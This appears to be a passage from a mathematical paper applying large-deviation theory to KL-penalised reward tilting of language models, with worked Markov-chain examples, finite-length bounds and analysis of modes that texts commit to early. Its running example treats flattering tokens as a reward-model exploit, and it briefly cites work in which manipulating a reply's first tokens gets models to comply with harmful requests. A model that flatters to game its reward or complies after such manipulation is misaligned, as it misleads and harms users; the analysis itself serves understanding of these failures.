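In real text, each token depends on more than one previous token. Burenev and colleagues write that the eigenvalue formula breaks down for rewards that involve three or more consecutive terms. This is true if the states are single tokens, but larger states remove the problem. If a state consists of the last two tokens, a reward on three consecutive tokens is a reward on one move between states. Balasundaram and Rameshwar do this with the last k − 1 tokens and the prompt as the state. But the matrix grows quickly with the length of the state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are already 2.5 billion two-token states.

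Unlimited memory needs infinitely many states, which means the chain must meet extra conditions. For the frequencies with which a chain visits its states, de Acosta shows in *Large Deviations for Markov Chains* that the lower bound holds whenever the chain is irreducible, which for a countable set of states means that it can get from any state to any other. The upper bound also requires that, for each b > 0, the chain returns to some finite set of states quickly enough that the return time τ has a finite E[exp(bτ)]. Kontoyiannis and Meyn, in *Large Deviations Asymptotics and the Spectral Theory of Multiplicatively Regular Markov Processes*, extend the eigenvalue formula to continuous states under a condition that makes the chain tend to return to a central region. If the state is the whole text so far, none of these conditions holds while the text is growing, because no state ever recurs.

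### A chain of plain and flattering tokens

Suppose a language model writes only two kinds of token, plain (A) and flattering (B). After a plain token, the next is flattering with probability 0.1. After a flattering token, the next is flattering with probability 0.5. In the long run, moves from A to B must balance moves from B to A, so one token in six is flattering. Suppose that a reward model gives 1 for each flattering token and 0 for each plain one. With rows and columns in the order A, B, the tilted matrix is

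G_η = [ 0.9, 0.1 · e^η ; 0.5, 0.5 · e^η ].

If exp(η) = 2, the KL coefficient β is about 1.44 and the matrix becomes [0.9, 0.2; 0.5, 1.0]. Its eigenvalues solve ρ² − 1.9ρ + 0.8 = 0. The larger eigenvalue is ρ ≈ 1.270, so Λ ≈ 0.239.

The average reward and the KL rate of the tilted policy both follow from Λ. Differentiating log E_ref[exp(η R_T)] with respect to η gives the tilted policy's expected total reward, so its average reward per token approaches Λ'(η). The log-ratio of the tilted to the reference probability of a text is η R_T − log E_ref[exp(η R_T)]. Averaging this over the tilted policy and dividing by T gives a KL rate that approaches

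η Λ'(η) − Λ(η).

At exp(η) = 2, the average reward rises from 0.167 under the reference policy to 0.578, and the KL rate is about 0.162 nats per token. The table's last column shows what the average reward would be if tokens were independent with the same one-in-six share of flattery.

| exp(η) | ρ | Λ | Average reward | KL rate | Average reward, independent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 |
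| 1.5 | 1.109 | 0.103 | 0.368 | 0.046 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 1.270 | 0.239 | 0.578 | 0.162 | 0.286 |
| 4 | 2.159 | 0.770 | 0.888 | 0.461 | 0.444 |
| 8 | 4.124 | 1.417 | 0.963 | 0.586 | 0.615 |

The same tilt produces much more flattery in the chain than with independent tokens, because one flattering token makes further ones more likely. Independent tokens would need exp(η) = 6.9 instead of 2 to reach a flattery rate of 0.578, and their KL rate would be 0.432 instead of 0.162. As η grows, the chain's KL rate approaches log 2 ≈ 0.69, because the reference policy continues a run of flattery with probability 0.5 per token. For independent tokens the limit is log 6 ≈ 1.79.

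### The cheapest set of transitions

The rate function has a second form that shows how an unusual average comes about. Let θ_ij be the fraction of moves in a text that go from i to j, let θ_i = Σ_j θ_ij be the fraction that start from i, and let b_ij = θ_ij/θ_i. In a long text the chain enters each state about as often as it leaves it, so Σ_i θ_ij must equal θ_j. Under this constraint,

I(a) = min over θ of { Σ_{i,j} θ_ij log(b_ij / P_ij) : Σ_{i,j} θ_ij r_ij = a }.

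The sum being minimised is the KL rate between a chain with transition probabilities b and the reference chain. As with the tilted coin, a text with move frequencies θ is typical for the chain b, and the reference policy gives that text a probability lower than the chain b gives it, by a factor of about exp(−T Σ θ_ij log(b_ij/P_ij)). Many frequencies θ can produce the same average reward a, and the most probable of them determines the exponent. Balasundaram and Rameshwar derive the formula from a known large-deviation principle for the move frequencies. They apply the contraction principle, which carries that result over to any continuous function of the frequencies, here the average reward.

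The average reward fixes the share of flattering tokens in the two-state chain, but not their arrangement. At a share of 0.578, the KL rate from the reference chain is 0.300 if flattering tokens appear independently of each other. The lowest possible rate for that share is 0.162, which occurs when about 12 tokens in every 100 begin a run of flattery and the runs average 4.7 tokens, compared with 2 under the reference policy. These longer runs give a lower KL rate than independent placement because the reference policy seldom starts a run but readily continues one.

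As with independent tokens, I(a) is also the lowest KL rate at which a policy can reach an average reward of a. Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that the highest average reward within a KL rate of δ is therefore the highest a with I(a) ≤ δ. It equals Λ'(η), where η solves ηΛ'(η) − Λ(η) = δ. They need this result to compare the tilted policy with best-of-n sampling, which draws n texts from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. With n = exp(δT) draws, the best text typically reaches the highest average whose probability is not much below 1/n, which is the a with I(a) = δ.

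### Texts of finite length

The Gärtner–Ellis theorem gives a limit, and real texts end. For chains with finitely many states, Moulos and Anantharam prove a Chernoff bound that holds at every length and from any starting state:

P(S_T ≥ a) ≤ K · exp(−T · I(a)), for a above the mean

The constant K does not depend on a or T. If every move has positive probability, K is at most the largest ratio P_ik/P_jk, where P_ik and P_jk are the probabilities of entering state k from states i and j. For independent tokens, all these ratios are 1 and the bound reduces to the classical one. In the two-state chain, the largest ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5.

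If a bound on the probability must hold for all a, the constant multiplying exp(−T · I(a)) cannot be replaced by a factor that shrinks with T. By the central limit theorem, the average exceeds the mean by an amount of order 1/√T with a probability that does not vanish as T grows, and exp(−T · I(a)) does not vanish at these values of a either. For a fixed a, however, the probability has an additional factor of order 1/√T, as in Cramér's expansion. Kontoyiannis and Meyn derive this factor, with a separate version for rewards that take evenly spaced values, such as counts.

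A Hoeffding bound is looser but simpler, because it replaces I(a) with a quadratic:

P(S_T ≥ a) ≤ K · exp( −T (a − μ)² / (2σ²) )

Here μ is the long-run mean, and σ² is the largest value of Λ''(η) over η ≥ 0. In the two-state chain, σ² is 0.75, three times the value for independent rewards between 0 and 1.

The following estimates are for the probability that a 100-token text, starting after a plain token, has at least 58 flattering tokens.

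| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Exact count | 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Exponent with the 1/√T factor | 5.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| exp(−T · I(a)) alone | 8.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Chernoff bound, K = 5 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Hoeffding bound, K = 5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Exact count if tokens were independent | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The Chernoff bound is about 75 times too large, but ignoring the dependence between tokens makes the probability too small by a factor of almost 500 billion.

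Older Hoeffding bounds can be sharper for particular chains. Moulos and Anantharam cite one by León and Perron for reversible chains, whose statistics are the same forwards and backwards. It multiplies the variance term for independent tokens by (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of P, provided λ is not negative. Every two-state chain with both moves possible is reversible. Here λ = 0.4, so 100 tokens of this chain count as about 43 independent ones in the bound.

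These constants are worse for realistic language models. If a word is almost certain after one token but has probability 10⁻⁷ after another, the largest ratio is about 10⁷, and the bound is useless until T · I(a) exceeds about 16.

Longer memory can also violate the assumptions. Moulos and Anantharam require that the chain can move between any two of its highest-reward states without leaving that set. If a state is the last two tokens, each plain (A) or flattering (B), and the reward counts flattering tokens, the highest-reward states are AB and BB. The chain can't return from BB to AB without passing through BA, which is outside the set. An older form of the Chernoff bound still applies, but its constant depends on a.

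For the tilted policy, the limits are accurate even at moderate lengths. At exp(η) = 2, starting after a plain token, E_ref[exp(η R_T)] is very close to 0.734 · 1.270^T. The tilted policy therefore writes 56.9 flattering tokens in 100 on average, while the limit gives 57.8, and its total KL is 15.9 nats instead of 16.2. The shortfall of 0.87 tokens is nearly the same at every length, so it is proportionally larger in short texts. For 10 tokens, the average is 4.9, while the limit gives 5.8.

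## What does the tilted policy do in a long text scored at every token?

The growth rate Λ gives the tilted policy's average reward and KL rate in a long text, but not its next-token probabilities. For a Markov chain with an additive reward, we can compute those probabilities exactly. They depend on position only near the end of the text. Before that, the tilted policy follows one fixed set of transition probabilities, which define a chain called the driven process.

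### Transition probabilities that change with position

Let y_0 be the state just before the first scored token. With the values of the h-function after token t in a column h^(t), and every entry of h^(T) equal to 1, the backward recursion is

h^(t) = G_η h^(t+1),

and the tilted policy moves from state a to state b at token t with probability

p^(t)(a, b) = G_η(a, b) · h^(t)(b) / h^(t−1)(a).

Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that this form of the h-transform makes the tilted policy a Markov chain whose transition probabilities depend on t. Chetrite and Touchette proved the same for continuous-time processes and believed the observation was new.

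Take the chain of plain (A) and flattering (B) tokens again, with exp(η) = 2 and the tilted matrix [0.9, 0.2; 0.5, 1.0]. For the last token, h^(T) = (1, 1) and h^(T−1) = (1.1, 1.5), so a flattering token follows a plain one with probability 0.2/1.1 = 0.182. One token earlier, h^(T−2) = (1.29, 2.05), and the probability is 0.2 · 1.5/1.29 = 0.233. Continuing backwards gives:

| Tokens still to come after this one | A to B | B to B |
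|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.182 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.233 | 0.732 |
| 2 | 0.261 | 0.761 |
| 3 | 0.276 | 0.774 |
| 5 | 0.288 | 0.784 |
| 10 | 0.291 | 0.787 |
| limit | 0.291 | 0.787 |
| reference policy | 0.100 | 0.500 |

### The driven process

The probabilities settle because repeated multiplication by G_η turns any positive column into a multiple of the principal right eigenvector h, the column with G_η h = ρh. Far from the end, h^(t) is therefore close to a multiple of h, and h^(t−1) is close to ρ times the same multiple. The multiple cancels in the ratio, which leaves

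p(a, b) = G_η(a, b) · h(b) / (ρ · h(a)).

Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove this limit for every position, including the first token, whose distance from the end grows without bound. The name "driven process" comes from Chetrite and Touchette, who trace the underlying transform for Markov chains to work by Miller.

In the example, h = (1, 1.851), so in a long text the expected exponential of the reward still to come is 1.85 times as large after a flattering token as after a plain one. Far from the end, the transition probabilities approach 0.2 · 1.851/1.270 = 0.291 from A to B and 1.0/1.270 = 0.787 from B to B. Each step back from the end multiplies the distance from these limits by roughly 0.630/1.270 ≈ 0.50, the ratio of the second eigenvalue of G_η to the largest. With seven tokens still to come, both probabilities are within 0.001 of their limits. If the two largest eigenvalues are nearly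 equal, the end of the text affects the probabilities much further back.

Let g be the principal left eigenvector of G_η, a row vector with g G_η = ρg, scaled so that Σ_a g(a)h(a) = 1. In the long run, the driven process spends a fraction g(a)h(a) of its time in state a. For flattering tokens this fraction is 0.578, which matches the average reward found earlier from the derivative of Λ.

Reweighting by the immediate reward alone would apply the first row of the table, 0.182 and 0.667, at every position. Compared with the driven process, this would lower the average reward from 0.578 to 0.353 and the KL rate from 0.162 to 0.040. The objective (reward minus β times KL) would fall from 0.345 to 0.295 per token, which is still above the reference policy's 0.167.

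In a two-state chain, the immediate rule's only error is that it is too weak. At exp(η) = 2, it multiplies the odds of a flattering token by 2 whatever the current token is, while the driven process multiplies them by 3.70. The immediate rule at exp(η) = 2 is the same as the driven process at exp(η) = 1.47. With more states, changing the strength of the tilt usually can't correct the immediate rule, because it treats all unrewarded tokens alike and the driven process usually doesn't.

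The driven process also solves an optimisation problem. Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that it has the highest average reward among stationary chains within a given KL rate of the reference chain. Chetrite and Touchette (2015), in *Variational and optimal control representations of conditioned and driven processes*, derive it more generally, both from variational principles and as the solution of an optimal control problem. A policy that ignores position therefore loses very little. Over 100 tokens, starting after a plain token, following the driven process up to the last token lowers the total objective by 0.07 from a maximum of about 34. The loss is almost the same for longer texts.

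### The beginning and the end of the text

In a long text, the tilted policy uses the driven transition probabilities from the first token on, but the probability that a token is flattering takes a little longer to settle. If y_0 is plain, this probability is 0.29, 0.44 and 0.51 for the first three tokens, and it approaches 0.578 for later ones.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar instead draw y_0 at random. The tilt then multiplies each state's starting probability by that state's entry in h^(0) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If y_0 follows the reference chain's long-run shares, the tilt raises its probability of being flattering from 0.167 to 0.270, even though y_0 earns no reward itself.

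At the end of the text, the transition probabilities themselves change. Fewer tokens remain for a flattering token to influence, so the tilted policy is less likely to choose one. The last token is flattering with probability 0.425. In Chetrite and Touchette's general result, the final state follows g, rescaled to sum to one, while states in the interior follow the product of g and h. The tilted policy produces 0.87 fewer flattering tokens than the long-text limit predicts, with 0.57 of the shortfall at the beginning and 0.30 at the end.

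A scored passage can also have unscored text on both sides. *Large deviations conditioned on large deviations I* (2018) divides the timeline of such a process into five regions and derives the dynamics in each. The process starts in a typical state far in the past, becomes quasi-stationary in the middle region, and finally relaxes to its usual behaviour. Earlier results covered only the middle region.

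In the two-state chain, the tilt affects the last few unscored tokens before a long scored passage. The probability of moving from a plain token to a flattering one is 0.171 at the last unscored token, 0.127 at the token before it, and 0.111 at the one before that. After the scored passage there is no reward left, so the reference transition probabilities apply again at once, but the share of flattering tokens takes a few tokens to fall back to one in six.

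Some large deviations happen entirely near the end of the time interval. Chetrite and Touchette study a random motion that is constantly pulled back towards zero (an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process) and condition it to end at aT, where T is the duration. The process behaves as if unconditioned for almost the whole time, then climbs to its target in a final stretch whose length does not grow with T. The formula for the driven process gives the original process here, which is correct before that stretch but omits the climb. Conditioning Brownian motion, which has no pull towards zero, in the same way adds a constant drift a throughout.

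### How the pressure is distributed

The KL divergence between the tilted and reference next-token probabilities measures how much the reward changes the policy at a given position. In the interior of the text, it is 0.142 nats after a plain token and 0.176 after a flattering one, which averages to the KL rate of 0.162. The expected divergence at the last token is only 0.044 nats, because the policy there responds to just one token's reward.

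If the flattering tokens are an exploit of the reward model, the pressure towards the exploit is therefore spread evenly over the text, away from its two ends. A token 200 places into a long text is as likely to be flattering as one 2,000 places in, and doubling the length roughly doubles both the extra flattery and the total KL. The pressure can vary between contexts, and in a larger chain it may be concentrated in a few states, but these states recur throughout the text.

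This conclusion depends on the assumptions that the reward scores every token by the same rule and that the reference policy has the same transition probabilities throughout the text. A reply with a distinctive opening and closing violates the second assumption, even if the reward is additive.

### Conditioning, tilting and driving

Instead of tilting, a developer could sample many texts from the reference policy and keep only those with an average reward of a. Chetrite and Touchette compare three processes: the reference process conditioned on this average, the exponentially tilted process and the driven process. The first corresponds to the microcanonical ensemble in statistical mechanics, which describes a system with a fixed energy. The second corresponds to the canonical ensemble, which describes a system that exchanges energy with a heat bath.

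Their notion of agreement is logarithmic equivalence. Two distributions P and Q over texts of length T are equivalent in this sense if

(1/T) log( P(y)/Q(y) ) → 0 as T → ∞

for nearly all texts y that either distribution generates. The probabilities themselves may differ, as long as their ratio does not grow or shrink exponentially with length.

For the driven and tilted processes with the same starting state, the ratio has an exact form:

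driven probability / tilted probability = [ h(y_T)/h(y_0) ] · E_ref[ exp(η R_T) ] / ρ^T

All the intermediate values of h cancel. In the two-state chain, starting after a plain token, the ratio is close to 0.73 for long texts that end in a plain token and 1.36 for those that end in a flattering one. The ratio stays near these values as the text gets longer, so its logarithm divided by the number of tokens goes to zero.

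The conditioned process is further from the tilted one. If we condition on exactly 58 flattering tokens in 100, texts with any other count get probability zero. The remaining texts keep their relative probabilities, and each becomes about 21 times as likely as under the tilted policy, because the tilted policy produces exactly 58 flattering tokens with probability 0.047. This factor grows only like √T with the text length T, so the two distributions are still logarithmically equivalent.

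The conditioned texts also resemble output from the driven process. Among all 100-token reference texts that start after a plain token and contain exactly 58 flattering tokens, 30.1% of moves from a plain token lead to a flattering one, and 78.6% of moves from a flattering token lead to another. The corresponding rates in the driven process are 29.1% and 78.7%. The final token is flattering in 43% of the conditioned texts, so they show the same boundary effect as the tilted policy.

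The conditioned process and the tilted policy can fluctuate differently. The conditioned process has exactly 58 flattering tokens every time, while the tilted policy's count has a mean of 57 and a standard deviation of about 8.5. Chetrite and Touchette show that time averages in general, such as the frequency of some other token, have the same typical values under both processes, but that atypical values can have different probabilities. The tilted and driven processes agree more closely, because they also share the rate functions of these averages, unless the deviations arise at the boundary.

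Conditioning matches tilting only if the rate function I is convex at a and η is its slope there. If I has a corner at a, η can be any value between the slopes on the two sides. Finite chains like this one always satisfy the convexity condition for averages that some tilt can reach, because their Λ is differentiable. If I is not convex at a, no tilt strength reproduces the conditioned process. For the step from tilting to driving, Chetrite and Touchette also assume a gap between the two largest eigenvalues, which these chains have too.

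### The Gibbs conditioning principle for Markov chains

When tokens are independent, a token from a text with an unusually high average reward follows the tilted distribution (the Gibbs conditioning principle). Csiszar, Cover and Choi (1987), in *Conditional Limit Theorems under Markov Conditioning*, extend this result to finite Markov chains and to rewards on pairs of neighbouring tokens.

They condition on an average reward of at least a and fix the starting state. As the text grows, the probabilities of the first m tokens converge to those of the Markov chain with the lowest KL rate from the reference chain among all chains whose long-run average reward is at least a. The theorem requires that some chain using only permitted moves has an average reward strictly above a. The limiting chain has the same eigenvector formula as the driven process. If this chain is also aperiodic, any block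 of m tokens far from both ends follows its stationary version.

Conditioning can make independent tokens dependent. Suppose each flip of a fair coin earns a reward of 1 if it repeats the previous flip. Given that at least 80% of the flips in a long sequence are repeats, the flips behave like those of a coin that repeats its previous result with probability 0.8.

The theorem also covers forbidden moves. Given that a fair coin never lands heads twice in a row, the probability of heads after tails is 0.382 away from the ends of a long run. Masking would keep it at 0.5. The conditioned probability is lower because heads requires the next flip to be tails, which happens only half the time with a fair coin. Schroeder (1993) proves conditional limit theorems of this type for more general state spaces in *I-Projection and Conditional Limit Theorems for Discrete Parameter Markov Processes*.

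A random starting state needs separate treatment. Csiszar and colleagues show that, even in simple cases, independent tokens need not follow the limit chain's stationary distribution from the first position, and they left the correct limit as an open problem. The tilted policy has the same mismatch in the two-state chain, where y_0 is flattering with probability 0.270 and interior tokens are flattering with probability 0.578. For independent tokens, the mismatch disappears if the pair scoring treats the first token as following the last, because the text then forms a ring with no boundary.

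## What happens when a text commits early to one of several modes?

The driven process spreads its pressure evenly over a long text because the chain of plain and flattering tokens keeps returning to both states. Many features of real text don't keep switching like this. A reply that begins in English rather than French, or refuses a request rather than complying, usually stays that way to the end. In this section, a mode is a lasting choice of this kind.

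Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, treat a model's output as a mixture of sub-populations, such as stories about cats and stories about dogs. To find when a text commits to one, they cut off its last tokens and let the same model write new ones. If the cut removes the first mention of the cat, the new story may be about a dog, but after a later cut it stays about the cat. The change often happens within a few tokens, which they call a critical window. They find such windows in three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on seven mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, and the windows often coincide with a mistake in the reasoning. So a text can commit in the middle as well as at the opening. For refusal, the opening seems to matter most, because in work they cite, manipulating the first few tokens of the reply gets Llama models to comply with harmful requests.

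### One growth rate per mode

Suppose a text picks mode m at the start with probability w_m and never leaves it. Then

E_ref[ exp(η R_T) ] = Σ_m w_m · E_m[ exp(η R_T) ],

where E_m is the expectation within mode m. Each expectation on the right grows like exp(T Λ_m(η)), and for long texts the largest exponent dominates the sum. The weights w_m drop out, because (1/T) log w_m goes to zero. This leaves

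Λ(η) = max over m of Λ_m(η).

Each Λ_m may be smooth, but their maximum, Λ, has a kink wherever a different mode's Λ_m becomes the largest. Every Λ_m is zero at η = 0, and its slope there is that mode's average reward. If those averages differ, Λ has a kink at η = 0, but the Gärtner–Ellis theorem requires Λ to be differentiable there.

The curves can also cross at a positive η. Suppose every token in mode A earns 0.5, while each token in mode B independently earns 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Then Λ_A = η/2 and Λ_B = log(0.6 + 0.4 e^η). Mode A has the higher average reward under the reference policy, but tilting can raise the average only in B, because A's reward is constant. The curves cross at exp(η) = 2.25, where the slope of Λ jumps from 0.5 to 0.6. Physicists call such a jump a first-order phase transition. If the reference policy picks each mode half the time and writes 500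 tokens, the tilted policy picks B with probability 0.006 at exp(η) = 2 and 0.997 at exp(η) = 2.5.

### Why the formula gives only a convex hull

The same dominance argument gives the rate function. The probability of an average near a is a weighted sum over modes, and the mode in which this average is least unlikely dominates, so

I(a) = min over m of I_m(a).

The rate function I is a minimum of convex functions, so it is usually not convex. The Legendre transform of Λ is always convex, because it is a maximum of straight lines, so it can't equal I when I is not convex. It equals the convex hull of I, which is the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds I.

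Burenev and colleagues work out an example that applies directly to texts. A text draws Y = +1 or −1 at the start with equal probability, and each token then earns Y plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The true rate function for an average reward of a per token is the smaller of (a − 1)²/2 and (a + 1)²/2. It is ½ at a = 0, so the probability that 100 tokens average near zero is of order e^(−50). The scaled cumulant generating function is Λ(η) = |η| + η²/2, which has a kink at zero. Its Legendre transform matches the true rate function beyond ±1 but is zero everywhere between −1 and 1, which wrongly implies that averages there are not exponentially rare.

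The upper bound in the Gärtner–Ellis theorem holds despite the kink, so the convex hull still gives a valid upper bound on the probability, but this bound is loose between the modes.

### Conditioning and tilting come apart

In the same example, half of the reference texts whose average is close to zero have Y = +1 and noise averaging −1, and the other half have the signs reversed. No tilt produces such texts. Texts from the tilted policy average near 1 + η when η > 0 and near −1 + η when η < 0. At η = 0 the tilted policy is the reference policy, whose texts average near +1 or −1.

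Touchette (2014), in *Equivalence and nonequivalence of ensembles*, explains this with an identity that holds at every length. To sample from the tilted policy, one can first draw a total reward from its distribution under the tilt, and then draw a text from the reference policy conditioned on that total. The tilted policy is therefore a mixture of conditioned policies, and it resembles the one with average a only if averages near a are typical under the tilt. The mismatch per token is

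lim (1/T) KL(conditioned ‖ tilted) = I(a) − η a + Λ(η),

which is zero exactly under the convexity condition already given for conditioning to match tilting: I equals its convex hull at a, and η is its slope there. For a = 0 in the example, the mismatch is at least 0.5 nats per token at every η, so over 100 tokens the two policies differ by at least about 50 nats. As η varies, the typical average under the tilt jumps over the whole non-convex interval.

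In physics, non-convex rate functions occur in systems with long-range forces, such as gravitating particles. With short-range forces, one can divide a large system into parts that barely affect one another, and Touchette notes that this makes the entropy (the negative of the rate function) concave. A mode acts like a long-range force because the language of the first sentence still influences the five-hundredth token.

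### A rare mode with a small advantage

Let the first token decide the mode. The reference policy picks B with probability 0.001. Every token in mode B earns 0.1, every token in mode A earns nothing, and the text has 500 tokens. A text in B then earns 50 in total, so the tilted policy picks B with probability

0.001 · e^(50η) / (0.999 + 0.001 · e^(50η)).

Under the tilted model, the probability of the rewarded mode is 0.13 at η = 0.1 and 0.96 at η = 0.2. The two modes are equally likely at η = log(999)/50 ≈ 0.138, where the expected reward is 0.05 per token, although every text has a reward of either 0 or 0.1 per token.

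The reward is additive, but the tilt changes only the first token's distribution. Once that token sets the mode, all continuations have the same reward, so the tilted policy matches the reference policy exactly. At η = 0.2, the first token accounts for the entire KL of 6.4 nats. Reweighting by the immediate reward alone would raise the probability of B from 0.001 to only 0.00102.

Only the product of η and the length matters here:

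| η | P(mode B), 50 tokens | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.13 |
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.13 | > 0.999 |
| 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.96 | > 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.13 | > 0.999 | > 0.999 |

As texts get longer, the switch moves towards η = 0, where Λ has its kink. The limit is misleading for a text of fixed length, because Λ does not depend on mode B's reference probability of 0.001. A better approximation at 500 tokens subtracts log(1000)/500 ≈ 0.014 nats per token from Λ_B to account for mode B's rarity, and compares the result with Λ_A. The two are equal at η ≈ 0.138, which is where the switch happens.

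### Strategy collapse in training

Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove a similar result in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* for the strategies a model uses to solve a problem. They define a strategy as a group of texts whose probabilities rise and fall together under training updates. The KL-penalised optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy if the reward gap between it and the second best, divided by β, exceeds a finite threshold. If the best strategy has reference probability w, the tilt formula gives log[(1 − w)(1 − ε)/(w ε)] as a sufficient threshold for it to receive a 1 − ε share of the probability. In the two-mode example, a 95% share requires a scaled gap of 9.85, which the reward gap of 50 reaches at η = 0.197.

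They offer the theorem to explain why divergence penalties fail to prevent a collapse they observe. In their experiments with Qwen and Phi models trained on automatically checked answers, accuracy rises and then drops abruptly, even with a KL penalty. The exact tilted policy can't account for this drop, at least on the training prompts. The derivative of its expected reward with respect to η is the variance of the reward, so a stronger tilt never lowers the expected reward. With rewards of 0 or 1, tilting also preserves the relative probabilities of all correct answers, so it can't replace one reliable strategy with another.

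*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has an explanation for lost variety that doesn't rely on the exact optimum. When β is small, the tilted policy may lie outside the set of distributions that the network can represent. The optimiser then drifts towards policies inside that set, and these concentrate on ever fewer valid outputs. The prediction is qualitative, but it shows that a model can lose variety in training without any switch in the ideal policy.

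### When a text can still change its mode

Modes are seldom completely permanent. Suppose that, in the 500-token example, a text in mode A moves to mode B with probability 0.0001 at each later token and never returns. About 95% of reference texts that start in A stay there to the end, so the modes look permanent in ordinary samples. At η = 0.2, a text from the tilted policy ends in B with probability 0.99 but starts there with probability only 0.17. Half of the tilted policy's texts are in B by about the 27th token, and 88% by the 100th.

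Late moves into B matter because there are many opportunities for them. Entering B at token t instead of the first token lowers the exponent by 0.1 · η · (t − 1), so at η = 0.2 a delay of 50 tokens reduces the weight of a text only by a factor of e. In effect, there are about 50 later chances of 0.0001 each, which add up to about 0.005, compared with a single chance of 0.001 at the opening. The switch in η still occurs, but whether it happens at the first token depends on how final the first choice is.

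If a text can move between modes in both directions, it can reach every mode from every other. Λ is then smooth, and a long enough text follows a driven process. The kink in Λ becomes a narrow bend, which is indistinguishable from a kink in texts too short to move between modes many times.

The chance of changing mode may also shrink as a text goes on, for example if a model becomes less likely to change language the more it has written in one. Dietz and Sethuraman (2004), in *Large deviations for a class of nonhomogeneous Markov chains*, study finite chains whose transition probabilities vary with position and converge to a limit. If the limiting chain can get from any state to any other, the large deviations are those of the limiting chain, however slow the convergence. If it splits into separate classes, the result depends on how fast the links between them fade:

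- If the links fade faster than exponentially, the classes act as permanent modes, and I is the minimum of their rate functions.
- If they fade more slowly than exponentially, moving between classes costs nothing on the exponential scale. The rate function is then the convex hull, and averages between those of the modes have exponent zero.
- If they fade like e^(−Ct) at position t, a text pays both for unusual averages within a class and for each move. Moving after a fraction v of the text adds Cv to the exponent per token, so early moves are cheaper.

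These results hold under regularity conditions on the convergence, and Dietz and Sethuraman give examples of anomalous behaviour without them.

### The end-of-text token

A language model stops when it writes a special end-of-text token. In the padded text that the theory uses, only padding follows this token, so it is an absorbing state, which the chain never leaves. Running and ended are therefore two modes, and a text can move only from running to ended.

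Suppose a running text ends with probability 0.002 at each step, so that it has about 500 tokens on average, and every token before the end earns 0.1. The ended mode contributes a growth rate of zero, and the running mode contributes log(0.998) + 0.1η. Hence

Λ(η) = max{ 0, log(0.998) + 0.1 η },

with a kink at η ≈ 0.020. Below the kink, the tilted policy ends the text with probability 1 − 0.998 · e^(0.1η) at each step. The average length is about 1,000 tokens at η = 0.01 and 9,800 at η = 0.019. Above the kink, the expectation E_ref[exp(η × reward)] is infinite unless there is a maximum length. With a large maximum, almost every text runs close to it. A positive reward for each token is thus enough to make the tilted policy write without stopping, even if the reward is the same for every word.

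Below the kink, a per-token limit also reveals little about the reference policy, because once a text has ended, its average reward over T padded positions goes to zero as T grows. One can instead study texts that are still running at token T. Chetrite and Touchette point out that Doob's transform is prominent in the theory of this case, which concerns processes conditioned never to reach an absorbing state and the "quasi-stationary" distributions they settle into.

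### Is a language model a Markov chain that mixes?

A model that reads at most K tokens at a time is a finite Markov chain if its state is the text in that window. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, work this out. The states are all sequences of up to K tokens, and once the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest. They leave aside the end-of-text token and prove that the chain has a unique stationary distribution. The reason is that the network's last layer gives every token a positive probability, so any full window can turn into any other within K steps. (Sampling rules that set small probabilities to zero remove this guarantee.)

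Formally, this settles the matter. On full windows, the chain satisfies the conditions of the Perron–Frobenius theorem, so Λ has no kinks for a reward computed from the window, and the driven process exists. The difficulty is how long a text must be before any of this applies. Zekri and colleagues bound the distance between the chain's n-step probabilities and its stationary distribution by

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

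where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. For GPT-3, they count about 10^9632 non-zero transition probabilities. Since ε can't exceed one divided by the number of full windows, the bound stays close to 1 for more than 10^9600 tokens.

The bound may be extremely pessimistic, and the opening's influence may fade much sooner in real models. But a small number of states doesn't guarantee fast mixing. Zekri and colleagues trained a toy model with two tokens and a window of three, which has 14 states. At a sampling temperature of 1, it took about 300 steps to converge. At a temperature of 0.2, which makes the most likely tokens much more dominant, it had not converged after a million steps.

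The theorem that rules out kinks therefore has no practical bearing on replies of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Whether the modes are permanent at these lengths depends on how often the model switches modes within a reply.

### Theorems for long memory

Some large-deviation theorems do without a finite memory. Cuneo and Raquépas (2023), in *Large deviations of return times and related entropy estimators on shift spaces*, use two decoupling conditions, which limit how strongly distant parts of a sequence may depend on each other. Let u be a passage of n tokens and v a later passage of any length. The conditions are:

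- Upper decoupling: P(u ξ v) ≤ C_n · P(u) · P(v) for every filler ξ of length τ_n between the passages.
- Selective lower decoupling: P(u ξ v) ≥ P(u) · P(v) / C_n for at least one filler ξ of length at most τ_n.

Both the filler length τ_n and log C_n must grow more slowly than n. The conditions cover irreducible Markov chains, many infinite-memory processes from statistical physics and some hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved chain generates the tokens. They don't require distant tokens to become independent. Under conditions of this kind, the average log-probability per token that a second distribution gives to the text, which is an additive reward, satisfies a large-deviation principle. Cuneo and Raquépas prove the principle first and then derive Λ from it. They can't use the Gärtner–Ellis theorem, which derives the principle from Λ, because in their setting Λ can have kinks and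 the rate function can fail to be convex.

Permanent modes satisfy the upper condition, because seeing that a text is in a mode of probability 0.001 can raise the probability of a later passage by a factor of at most 1,000. Permanent modes violate the lower condition, because no filler leads from a passage in mode A to a passage that only mode B can produce. For a language model, the lower condition requires that a short phrase, such as "In French:", always be enough to make any continuation about as likely as it would be on its own.

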